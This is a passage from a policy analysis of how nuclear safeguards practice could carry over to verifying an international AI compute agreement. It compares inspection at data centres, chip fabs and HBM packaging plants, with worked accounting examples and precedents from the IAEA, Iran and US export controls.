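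*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem down further, using a framework adapted from the IAEA's. Inspectors would have to confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that no declared cluster did anything else on a large scale, and that no large cluster had gone undeclared. Running a secret job on declared chips is much like feeding unrecorded uranium through a declared plant, and a hidden cluster corresponds to a secret plant. Because a cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

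Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to carry out these checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one tapping the traffic between them and one measuring things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. States could start using these three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The technical methods would probably remain open to evasion until engineers had built and attacked many prototypes.

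### An inventory of hardware

A more modest approach is to ask which of the IAEA's existing tools would carry over. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an equivalent of each in model development and in compute. Krawec judged the equivalents on technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility (the last being whether anyone could set the tool up within about a year).

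The tool most relevant to data centres is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility or in a material balance area. Krawec adapts it into a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which AI developers or data-centre operators would list their chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. They would send the report confidentially to a central authority, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA.

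Krawec thinks the idea is sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such reports. Krawec gives a high feasibility rating to a public database of open-source information about AI, which researchers could build without anyone's consent. The low rating reflects the politics of 2026 more than any difficulty in listing chips, and a compute agreement would presumably create the power to demand reports.

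A subtler problem with the derivation is that a nuclear inventory lists uranium and plutonium, whereas the hardware report would list the equivalent of centrifuges. Inspectors could use a list of chips to work out what a data centre could do, but they would still need some equivalent of the material accounts to learn what it had done.

### Closeness, output and burden

Of the five tests for a strategic stage, data centres do best on closeness to the prohibited item, because the chips there are already connected, powered and cooled. One can estimate how close they are, much as the IAEA estimates conversion times. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the level of training compute that had become a standard trigger for extra government scrutiny by 2024. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that, the time it takes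 in seconds is

10²⁶ / (number of H100-equivalents × 4 × 10¹⁴)

The first two rows below use cluster-size estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and from its *Huawei Horinger*.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 36 days |
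| Hypothetical small site | 10,000 | 290 days |

Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures assume that everything else is ready, here the code and the data. At the largest site, a developer could finish the run in less time than a state would need to turn separated plutonium into bomb parts. An inspector who came once a month would probably miss the run, so monitoring would have to be continuous or rely on records that the operator could not alter. This result depends heavily on the limit set by the agreement. At a limit of 10²⁸ operations, the largest site would need about 260 days to reach it.

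The output of a data centre is hard to measure, because a trained model is a file that can be sent out over a network. Inspectors would have to account for computation instead, by comparing the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total with power meters and other sensors. The gap between the two figures would correspond to material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards, and it would matter most at the largest sites. At Colossus 2, a gap of five per cent would represent the capacity of about 55,600 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 52 days.

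Checks at data centres would also burden other industries more than checks at an enrichment plant do, because a cloud data centre may rent the same chips to a bank one week and a drug company the next. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips are currently quite distinct from those in other equipment, so inspectors could at least ignore ordinary servers. Baker and colleagues would confine the checks to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and think a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. A high threshold would spare most customers but let larger violations through.

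### Whether there are too many sites

The most common objection is that there are too many data centres to inspect. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 facilities around the world, according to *Data Centers 2026* (2026). *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 large and very large data centres in China alone in 2023. Both counts include data centres that aren't used for AI, and many of the buildings store files or run websites.

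The number of large AI sites is far smaller. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five sites with the most power accounted for about a quarter of that total. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one site, usually if they are less than 10 km apart. The ceiling for inspecting a nuclear reactor is 50 man-days a year. At that rate, inspecting all 96 sites would take 4,800 man-days a year. The IAEA carried out 8,200 man-days of inspection in 1993.

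But these sites don't hold all the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the 13 large American sites then in the database held about 15 per cent of the compute delivered to customers worldwide. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The average share per site fell from more than one per cent to about half of one per cent, largely because the newly added sites included smaller ones. Inspectors would likewise need more visits to cover each further slice of the world's compute than they needed for the last. A separate Epoch AI database, which includes smaller installations, has more than 500 clusters.

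Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since the middle of that year. Developers evidently still see an advantage in putting many chips in one place. The number of sites looks manageable for an agreement that limits only the largest training runs, but much less so if the limit is low enough for a cluster of a few thousand chips to matter.

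### Spreading the work over several sites

A developer facing inspection at large sites could divide a training run among smaller ones. Belfield admits that advances in this technique would make the proposed agency much less attractive. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must therefore cover small data centres too. Baker and colleagues partly address the problem by counting thousands of chips under one owner's control as a large cluster wherever they are, which closes the legal loophole but doesn't make the chips easier to find.

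The size of the problem again depends on the limit. Matching Colossus 2 would take 14 sites as large as Huawei's at Horinger, or about 110 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Somebody would have to build, supply and staff all of them without attracting notice, and then link them. But ten of the smaller sites could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, ignoring losses from the slower connections between them. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, each would draw 8 to 9 megawatts. Epoch AI describes the smallest sites in its database only as below 50 megawatts, so such a site could easily be much smaller than those analysts now study.

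### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Inspectors can watch a data centre only if they know it exists. Large ones are hard to hide physically. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite and aerial photographs, mainly by measuring the chillers and cooling towers, and checks the result against permits and company statements. Construction also gives some warning. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, reaching one gigawatt took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of work. The method also works abroad. Epoch AI estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment at Horinger, using satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment, along with company disclosures and data on chips.

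But none of these owners was trying very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news outlets, other databases and social media among the ways its researchers discover sites, and they analyse the images in detail afterwards. Their success therefore shows that outsiders can measure a known site, but it is weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner had kept quiet, put the chips inside an existing factory and disguised the cooling. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six methods, and warn that locating a data centre falls far short of knowing how its owner uses it.

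A gigawatt site easily passes the secrecy test, but a ten-megawatt site may not. Chip records could help detect the smaller sites. One method that Baker and colleagues consider is checking that chips have not gone to undeclared data centres, which requires knowing how many chips were made. Belfield would have chipmakers, sellers and large buyers report each transfer to a registry, beginning with as few as six companies, and would let auditors trace chips from the fab to the data centre. A system designed around data centres would therefore still depend on information from further up the supply chain.

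## The view that chip factories are the stage to watch

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They liken chipmaking to enrichment because both need intricate processes and large resources. They also compare the compute behind a model with the fissile material in a bomb, since more of either makes the result more powerful. If finished chips correspond to enriched uranium, then chip factories correspond to enrichment plants and are where inspectors should go.

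Hendrycks and colleagues don't go that far. They rely on the threat of sabotage between great powers, and want to control chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Most of their measures therefore begin once a chip is for sale. The seller would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still in the data centre. Officials could then tell whether a known chip had been diverted, but they would need figures from the fab to find out whether anyone had made chips they didn't know about.

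### Uranium or centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues' closer match, in which a chip resembles a centrifuge, gives the fab a different role.

| | Chip as enriched uranium | Chip as centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| The fab resembles | An enrichment plant | A centrifuge workshop |
| The data centre resembles | A place where someone builds the weapon | An enrichment plant |
| Ordinary safeguards at the fab's counterpart | Yes | No |
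| Nearest precedent | IAEA checks on enrichment plants | Monitoring of centrifuge parts in Iran |

Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, so they don't cover workshops that make centrifuges. In INFCIRC/153, the IAEA defines a facility as a reactor, one of several kinds of processing plant, a separate store, or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. Centrifuge workshops contain no uranium, so they fall outside this definition.

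A chip is more like a centrifuge than like weapons-grade uranium. The uranium only needs to be shaped into bomb parts, whereas a chip or a centrifuge has to run for a long time before it produces anything dangerous. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 0.8 separative work units (SWU) a year, so one machine would need about 6,700 years to make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium. One H100, working at 40 per cent of its peak, would need about 7,900 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Neither machine is much of a threat alone. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the second depends on where the training limit is set.

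Advocates of fab inspection therefore have to show that it makes sense to watch the factory that builds the machines, rather than simply borrow the rule for enrichment plants. Nuclear inspectors have seldom watched such factories.

### Counting rotors in Iran

The main example is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It covered two centrifuge parts, the rotor, which is the thin-walled tube that spins, and bellows, which are flexible joints that allow a longer rotor. Both are hard to make. Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of these parts, and inspectors could count and number them. It also declared the machines that produced them, such as those that stretch metal into tubes or wind carbon fibre.

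The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that inspectors began continuously monitoring the workshops and their equipment in January 2016, partly with seals and cameras, to verify that Iran made rotors and bellows only for purposes the deal allowed. The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments step by step. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying them out altogether. In June 2022, it removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the deal.

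The agency concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it. Its inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement until two days before Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. They knew that the three declared plants held 125 full-sized cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) with more than 20,000 machines, but they had no reliable way to know how many other centrifuges Iran had built and stored.

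The IAEA judged from satellite images that Israeli and American attacks that month had damaged or destroyed buildings at workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. The attacks may have reduced Iran's ability to make more centrifuges, but they did not make it easier to count the centrifuges that had already left the workshops.

The gap remained in 2026. According to the IAEA (2026), its Board had asked in November 2025 for regular reports covering "the inventories of centrifuges and related equipment". The following June, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, noted that the agency still could not report their status and had stopped verification in Iran after 28 February. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never opened to inspectors, according to Reuters'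 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors also had no reliable count of the centrifuges Iran could install there.

The Iranian case is encouraging for chips in one way, because inspectors monitored the production of machine parts for five years with the owner's consent. It also shows how damaging an interruption is. Inspectors who miss a visit to a uranium store can weigh the uranium next time, but they can't return to a workshop and count the parts that left it last year. A compute agreement would begin with a similar gap in the records, because the world's fabs have already shipped millions of AI chips without inspectors there to count them. The gap would matter less as those chips wore out or fell behind newer ones.

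### Chip accounts

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was one of the earlier attempts to apply nuclear verification methods to chips. It compares verification under non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. The strongest system of each type had no known major failure, but an earlier version of IAEA safeguards, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

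Baker then considered how states might verify accounts of advanced AI chips. A state could cheat by getting chips to undeclared locations, by operating them there, or by tampering with the design features of chips at known locations. Tampering matters because Baker's system relies on verification mechanisms built into the chips. Baker roughly estimated that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear non-proliferation, or lower. This estimate assumes that the rules cover only compute-intensive development in data centres, and that nobody can evade them by using ordinary consumer chips.

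Three of the nuclear methods in Baker's survey could plausibly work at a fab. Inspectors could keep accounts of the fab's tools, so that it couldn't gain capacity without their knowledge. They could check the building against its drawings for unrecorded exits. Nuclear inspectors call this design verification, meaning the design of the plant rather than of its product. They could also monitor the known exits around the clock and count what leaves.

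Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put such counts at the start of a chain of custody. Inspectors would first locate chips, either through owners' declarations and visits or by monitoring fabs. Cameras in data centres or mechanisms on the chips would then show whether the chips had stayed where they should be. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread training over many sites and because few companies make the chips. They would also monitor data centres, but expect to learn more from tracking chips.

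Inspectors have two reasons to secure the supply chain. If they rely on visits and cameras, they need to know that nobody smuggled chips out before the first count. If they rely on chips that report their own location, they also need to know that the factory built the reporting mechanism correctly and made it hard to tamper with. Checking for smuggling requires counting chips, while checking the mechanism requires some knowledge of what is inside them, which is much harder to get.

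### Production under Article VI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed plan for fabs, in Article VI of its draft treaty. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or might be making them. The article covers memory chips as well as logic chips. Monitoring "will start with fabrication" and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer until the chip is in a declared data centre, so the fab is the first of several places to watch.

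If inspectors can't track what a plant makes, the plant must stop making AI chips until they can. INFCIRC/153 has no such rule. When the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but inspectors cannot close the plant. The stricter rule gives a chipmaker a strong reason to cooperate. It also gives the technical body, and the governments behind it, a way to halt a competitor's production by declaring the monitoring inadequate.

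The draft restricts sales of chips less than sales of the equipment that makes them. Members could normally sell chips to one another if the technical body tracked the sale. Selling chipmaking equipment would require consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a sale. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last a few years, whereas a country that built up its own fabs and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for much longer. For the same reason, the council could cap the number of AI chips that the world makes each year.

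The draft leaves the definitions of an AI chip and a production plant, along with the monitoring methods, to future annexes. Most of the difficulty lies in those three things, so Article VI shows more about what fab inspectors would have to achieve than about how they could do it.

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. For up to thirteen years, inspectors could be stationed outside factories that had made these missiles. Without needing to enter the factory, they could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile.

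Wafers are much easier to conceal. One person can lift a standard carrier, which holds 25 wafers. If each wafer has 45 working dies of the H100's size, the carrier holds 1,125 dies. Under the draft, anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s must keep them in a declared facility, and a single wafer has almost three times that many dies. Inspectors at a fab would therefore have to check bags as well as lorries, although a thief would still need a packaging plant to turn the dies into chips.

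As a fallback, Scher and colleagues suggest banning new AI chips if nobody can monitor production or prevent smuggling. They acknowledge that even a ban would need some monitoring of fabs, to confirm that they had closed or were making only other products.

### Lithography machines

As part of this scheme, inspectors with ASML's delivery records could list the fabs that have EUV lithography machines. ASML is still the only company that sells these machines, and it delivers a few dozen a year. Each is about the size of a bus, and the buyer depends on ASML's engineers to install and service it. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking such equipment to identify every relevant fab.

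But the list would leave out most of what China makes. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine there. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces AI chips for Huawei with older deep-ultraviolet machines, exposing the finest layers several times. Those machines are far more common, and companies other than ASML also make them. EUV records would be nearly useless for checking production in China, one of the two countries a compute agreement would most need to include.

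Even in Taiwan, the records would show only where advanced chips could come from. The same machine can print AI dies one day and phone processors the next, so inspectors would still have to look at the wafers to count how many AI dies a fab had made.

### Closeness, sites and output

Fabs do worse than data centres on closeness to the prohibited item, because several other companies still have to work on the dies before anyone can train a model with them. But the time this work takes gives inspectors more warning. If wafers went missing from a fab, inspectors would probably have months to look for them, whereas a developer at the largest data centre could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than three days.

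The best argument for watching chip factories is that there are so few of them. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent. In 2025, most AI chips came from versions of its five-nanometre process, which they thought only two or three plants supported. Newer chips have begun to move to TSMC's three-nanometre lines, and Chinese production adds a few more plants, but the total is still far smaller than the 96 large data-centre sites that Epoch AI counts.

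Each fab would need more inspection than a data centre, though. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at a monitored factory. Thirty inspectors working 220 days a year each would total 6,600 man-days at one plant, about four-fifths of what the IAEA used worldwide in 1993. Cameras and automatic counters could replace many of the inspectors, but inspection would run day and night because the fab does.

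A fab's output is easy to measure in one sense. Bare wafers arrive from a few silicon suppliers, and each should leave as a finished wafer or as scrap. Wafers can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies, so the material unaccounted for should be zero, and even a small discrepancy would matter. A fab that ships 10,000 wafers of AI dies a month, with 45 working dies on each, would lose 54,000 dies a year if one wafer in a hundred disappeared. Once packaged, those dies could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 54 days.

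Inspectors would also need to monitor scrapped dies. Chipmakers design large dies to work despite a few defects. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 processing blocks on the die but uses at most 132 of them. A die rejected for having too few working blocks might still be useful to someone evading the rules. Scher and colleagues address the same problem later in the supply chain by counting broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

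It is harder to tell which wafers to count. Die size alone is a poor test. The naked eye can distinguish a wafer with a few dozen dies of the H100's size from one with several hundred phone processors, but AMD's MI300X, a rival to the H100, uses eight small compute dies, each about as large as a phone processor. Scher and colleagues consider AI chips easy to recognise from their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits. But the memory is not yet attached when a wafer leaves the fab, and only someone who can examine the design can see the circuits.

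An inspector might do better to watch the masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer of a chip. Every product has its own set, and the fab cannot print a die without it. The IAEA's seals and counters would suit a mask store well. But someone would first have to establish which masks were for AI chips, and the designer would regard the masks as some of its most valuable secrets.

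The usual view is that secretly building a second fab would be much harder than hiding a centrifuge plant, though this is a large and separate question.

### The burden on other chips

The fabs that make AI dies also make processors for phones, laptops and cars. Scher and colleagues expect the effects on this other business to be relatively small, because finished AI chips are so different from other chips.

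Limiting checks to AI chips is reasonable for sales, since an inspector following AI servers has no need to follow phones, but it is less convincing at the factory exit. If inspectors checked only wafers labelled as AI dies, a fab that wanted to cheat would label its AI wafers as something else. Inspectors would therefore have to examine at least a sample of all wafers, including those belonging to companies with no interest in AI chips.

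Article VI also adds to the burden. Members could trade ordinary advanced chips freely among themselves, but could sell them to countries outside the agreement only with the technical body's authorisation and tracking. If the annexes defined advanced chips broadly, a phone maker would need permission to sell its latest model in a country that had not signed.

### Trade secrets

Chipmakers would probably object most to inspectors learning how they make their products. Harack and colleagues point out that TSMC and Nvidia stay ahead of their competitors partly through trade secrets. If states verified chip production together, some of those secrets could leak, and the companies' home governments would see this as an economic and even a military danger. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" unless someone develops a way to protect the secrets.

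Harack and colleagues also argue that examining finished chips cannot replace monitoring the factory. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and they know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory could try to photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it away and photograph the next, but that would leave the chip useless, and nobody has a method for proving that another chip is identical to it.

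How serious this is depends on the kind of cheating. If a state has to modify many chips, destroying a random sample may be enough. If one chip in a hundred has a hidden change that the laboratory would recognise, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, at a cost of about $9 million at 2025 prices. But if one modified chip among a million could open a secure cluster to an intruder, the same sample would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Harack and colleagues consider inspection after manufacture hopeless in such cases.

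They suggest putting the verification device outside the AI chip, so that inspectors would not have to trust the chip itself. The device could use older, simpler semiconductors, which are slower but which a laboratory can image reliably. Alternatively, rival states could design and build the critical parts together. If inspectors only need to tell one chip from another, adhesive glitter and a photograph might be enough, because the random pattern is difficult to copy.

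### Access to the centrifuge hall

The nuclear industry made a similar complaint, and INFCIRC/153 has several provisions that address it. Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The IAEA may give specific information about a state's plants only to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards. It may publish summaries only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Paragraph 46(b)(iv) lets a state request a special material balance area around a sensitive process step.

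A fab would fit this arrangement well. The boundary could enclose the whole production line, with bare wafers counted on the way in and finished wafers and scrap counted on the way out. Inspectors would not learn the temperatures, chemicals or order of operations, but they would learn how many wafers the fab scrapped and how much it made for each type of customer. Competitors would want those figures, so paragraph 5's protection of commercial secrets would be needed.

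A closed boundary was not enough at enrichment plants, because measurements at the edge could miss highly enriched uranium made secretly inside the hall. In 1980, six countries that had centrifuge technology or were developing it began work on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, as they called it, included Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. The operators wanted to protect their designs, and their governments also worried that inspectors might carry the technology to a country that wanted a bomb.

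In 1983 the participants settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. At a plant with a capacity of up to a million SWU a year, inspectors could ask to enter the centrifuge hall at unpredictable times, usually between four and twelve times a year. The operator had about two hours to let them in, which was long enough to cover sensitive equipment but too short to reconnect the centrifuges and remove the evidence. The inspectors followed an agreed route, looked for changes in the pipework and took measurements at agreed places, without having to see inside a centrifuge.

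Short, irregular visits might work at a fab for the same reason. An advanced wafer spends about three months in production, so a batch of undeclared AI dies would still be on the line during two or three monthly visits. The operator could hardly finish or hide the batch in two hours without leaving wafers unaccounted for.

The precedent, however, covers counting but not certifying a design. Inspectors in the centrifuge hall could determine how far the operator had enriched the uranium, regardless of the centrifuge's design, by measuring the uranium's radiation through the pipe or analysing a sample. A chip has no comparable property that would show whether its reporting mechanism was sound or whether it contained a back door. The sort of access the six countries arranged could therefore be enough for an agreement that relied on counting chips and inspecting data centres, but Harack and colleagues'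 objection would apply to one that relied on chips to report on themselves.

The six countries were also on good terms with one another, and each had similar secrets to protect. TSMC's most advanced fabs, however, are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Although Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, the agency has inspected its nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States, so foreign inspectors would not be new there. But Scher and colleagues assume that Washington and Beijing would each want to verify compliance independently, and in Taiwan that could mean Chinese officials stationed at a TSMC fab.

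## The view that memory and packaging are the stage to watch

A wafer of logic dies leaving a fab could be meant for many products, and an inspector may need the designer's secrets to find out which. There is much less doubt at a packaging plant, because a package that joins large logic dies to HBM is almost certainly an AI chip. An inspector can see the memory beside the dies before the lid goes on, or with an X-ray afterwards.

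Few products other than AI chips need HBM. According to the memory maker Micron, ordinary processors in modern systems use cheaper kinds of memory, while the graphics processors that do the heavy calculation use HBM. Exceptions include some supercomputer processors and a gaming chip that AMD sold in 2015, but phones, laptops and cars do not use HBM. Advocates of monitoring this stage can therefore argue that the chips an agreement would limit first become recognisable and countable here, and that monitoring it would leave most of the chip industry alone.

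American regulators have reasoned similarly. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has treated the combination of HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a sign that a chip probably needs a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer could get round this by ordering dies just below the transistor threshold, then hiring an outside packaging firm to combine them into a more powerful chip. The fab may never learn what became of its dies, and its contract may forbid it to examine the design. BIS therefore wanted to rely on facts that the fab and the packager could check between them, such as the number of transistors in the finished package.

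Few people would monitor only memory and packaging. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggests monitoring HBM production along with the fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) favours a system that follows each chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. The case for memory and packaging is that inspectors should count most carefully at this stage.

### From memory wafer to finished package

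An HBM stack consists of dies of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. In HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, a stack holds 4 to 16 memory dies and can move up to two terabytes of data a second, according to All About Circuits. An inspector does not need to follow the separate dies, because the stack leaves the memory maker as one tested object about a centimetre across.

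Most AI chips then go through a process that TSMC calls CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". *谁在抢CoWoS？*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the steps. The packager uses microscopic bumps to join the dies and memory stacks to an interposer, a layer with wiring much finer than a circuit board's, then mounts the assembly on a larger base. In the version most common today, small silicon bridges replace most of the interposer's silicon, which leaves room for more memory.

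An inspector could count at four places in the plant.

| Place | What to count | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | HBM stacks received | The memory maker's shipments |
| Die store | Logic dies received | The fab's shipments |
| Final test | Good packages shipped | The server maker's receipts |
| Scrap store | Rejects held and destroyed | Test results |

The memory count is the most trustworthy because the stacks usually come from a company other than the packager, often in a different country. A packager in Taiwan that wanted to hide a delivery would need the Korean seller to falsify its records too. The die count is less trustworthy because TSMC makes most of the dies and packages many of them itself.

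### Eight stacks to a package

Suppose a design uses eight stacks per package. In one month a plant, which started with empty stores, receives 800,000 stacks and reports 95,000 good packages and 3,000 rejects. The packages account for

8 × (95,000 + 3,000) = 784,000 stacks

That leaves 16,000 stacks to explain, which is 2 per cent of the delivery and enough for 2,000 more packages. Most of them are probably still in the building. The inspectors might find 13,600 in the memory store, 1,600 in 200 unfinished packages on the line, and 640 damaged ones in a sealed bin. That would leave 160 unaccounted for. As with wafers, the figure ought to be zero. The missing stacks would be enough for 20 packages, more than the 16 H100s' worth of chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without declaring them.

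The logic dies provide another check. Suppose the design uses two per package and the plant received 200,000. The good packages and rejects account for 196,000, which leaves 4,000, again enough for 2,000 packages. If the inspectors can find only 3,960 of these, the 40 missing dies and 160 missing stacks would make exactly 20 chips, which suggests that someone assembled 20 chips without recording them. If they find all 4,000, nobody has used the missing stacks in this design, and the inspectors should look for a counting error or a diversion of memory to another plant.

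A dishonest operator might also report good packages as rejects. Inspectors would have to test some of the rejects and then watch the rejects being destroyed. If 300 of the 3,000 rejects actually worked, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one working package.

The arithmetic fails if the operator brings in both unrecorded dies and unrecorded stacks, because the books would still balance. Inspectors would also need to monitor the exits, and the memory maker's accounts would have to be reliable.

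American law already contains a version of the stack count. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies send some older HBM to packaging plants without a licence. If the plant's owner is based outside the United States and a list of partner countries, the finished packages must go back to the company that exported the memory. The exporter then compares the number of stacks it sent with the number in the packages. A gap of more than 1 per cent is a warning sign, and the exporter must resolve it before shipping any more to the plant or the chip's designer. If the exporter cannot resolve the gap, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

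In the example above, the good packages contain 760,000 stacks, so the gap would be 5 per cent until the packager accounted for its rejects and inventory. The 1 per cent tolerance would be generous for an arms agreement, since it would allow 8,000 stacks, enough for 1,000 chips, to go missing every month. The exporter also does the counting, and it has a commercial interest in continuing to sell. But BIS evidently thought companies could keep such accounts without unreasonable trouble.

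### Who supplies the parts

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts the three main HBM makers' combined share of production at 97 per cent. The revenue shares below are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from the research firm Counterpoint, as cited in Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026). They add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Company | Country | Share of HBM revenue |
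|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 50% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% |
| Micron | United States | 18% |

SK Hynix had 64 per cent a year earlier. Samsung may have overtaken it by the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion, according to an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein reported in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based the estimate on Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company makes or packages its memory.

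Outsiders can therefore estimate the flow of HBM, but not accurately enough to replace inspectors. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, while Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix had earned 50% more than Samsung. Estimates that far apart would be little help to an inspector looking for a few thousand missing stacks.

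HBM is also expensive, so packagers and their customers already have good reason to know where every stack is. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

Shares in advanced packaging are harder to determine, but TSMC is clearly far ahead. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to its CoWoS process at a comparable scale or yield (the proportion of products that work). 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* that the research firm TrendForce expects CoWoS to remain the main packaging method for AI chips until at least 2028, with Intel taking some of the overflow.

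华尔街见闻 reported that Morgan Stanley expected the main customers to need 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027. These are wafers of interposers, not logic dies. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market rumours that TSMC's output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month by then. At 200,000 a month for a full year, TSMC would make 2.4 million wafers, about nine-tenths of the forecast demand for 2027. This rough comparison leaves out Intel's rival packaging method and most of the packaging China does for itself.

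### The control of December 2024

The best test so far of HBM as a control point came in December 2024, when the United States restricted its sale to China. Earlier American controls had covered AI chips and chipmaking tools, but Chinese designers could still buy HBM freely and join it to their own logic dies. The new rule required a licence for sales to anywhere in China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and officials would normally refuse one. It also bound Samsung and SK Hynix, because they make their memory with American equipment.

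The rule restricts memory stacks by their memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's data rate divided by its area. The limit is 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. In practice, this allows HBM2, introduced in 2016, under tight conditions and blocks every newer generation. An inspector could use the same measure to decide which stacks to count, since the product's data sheet lists both the data rate and the area.

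AI Frontiers reports that the US government signalled its intentions for nine months, during which Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung. The rule took effect on 2 December, but BIS gave companies until the end of the month to comply with most of it, according to its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Chinese buyers reportedly obtained another 7 million stacks that month.

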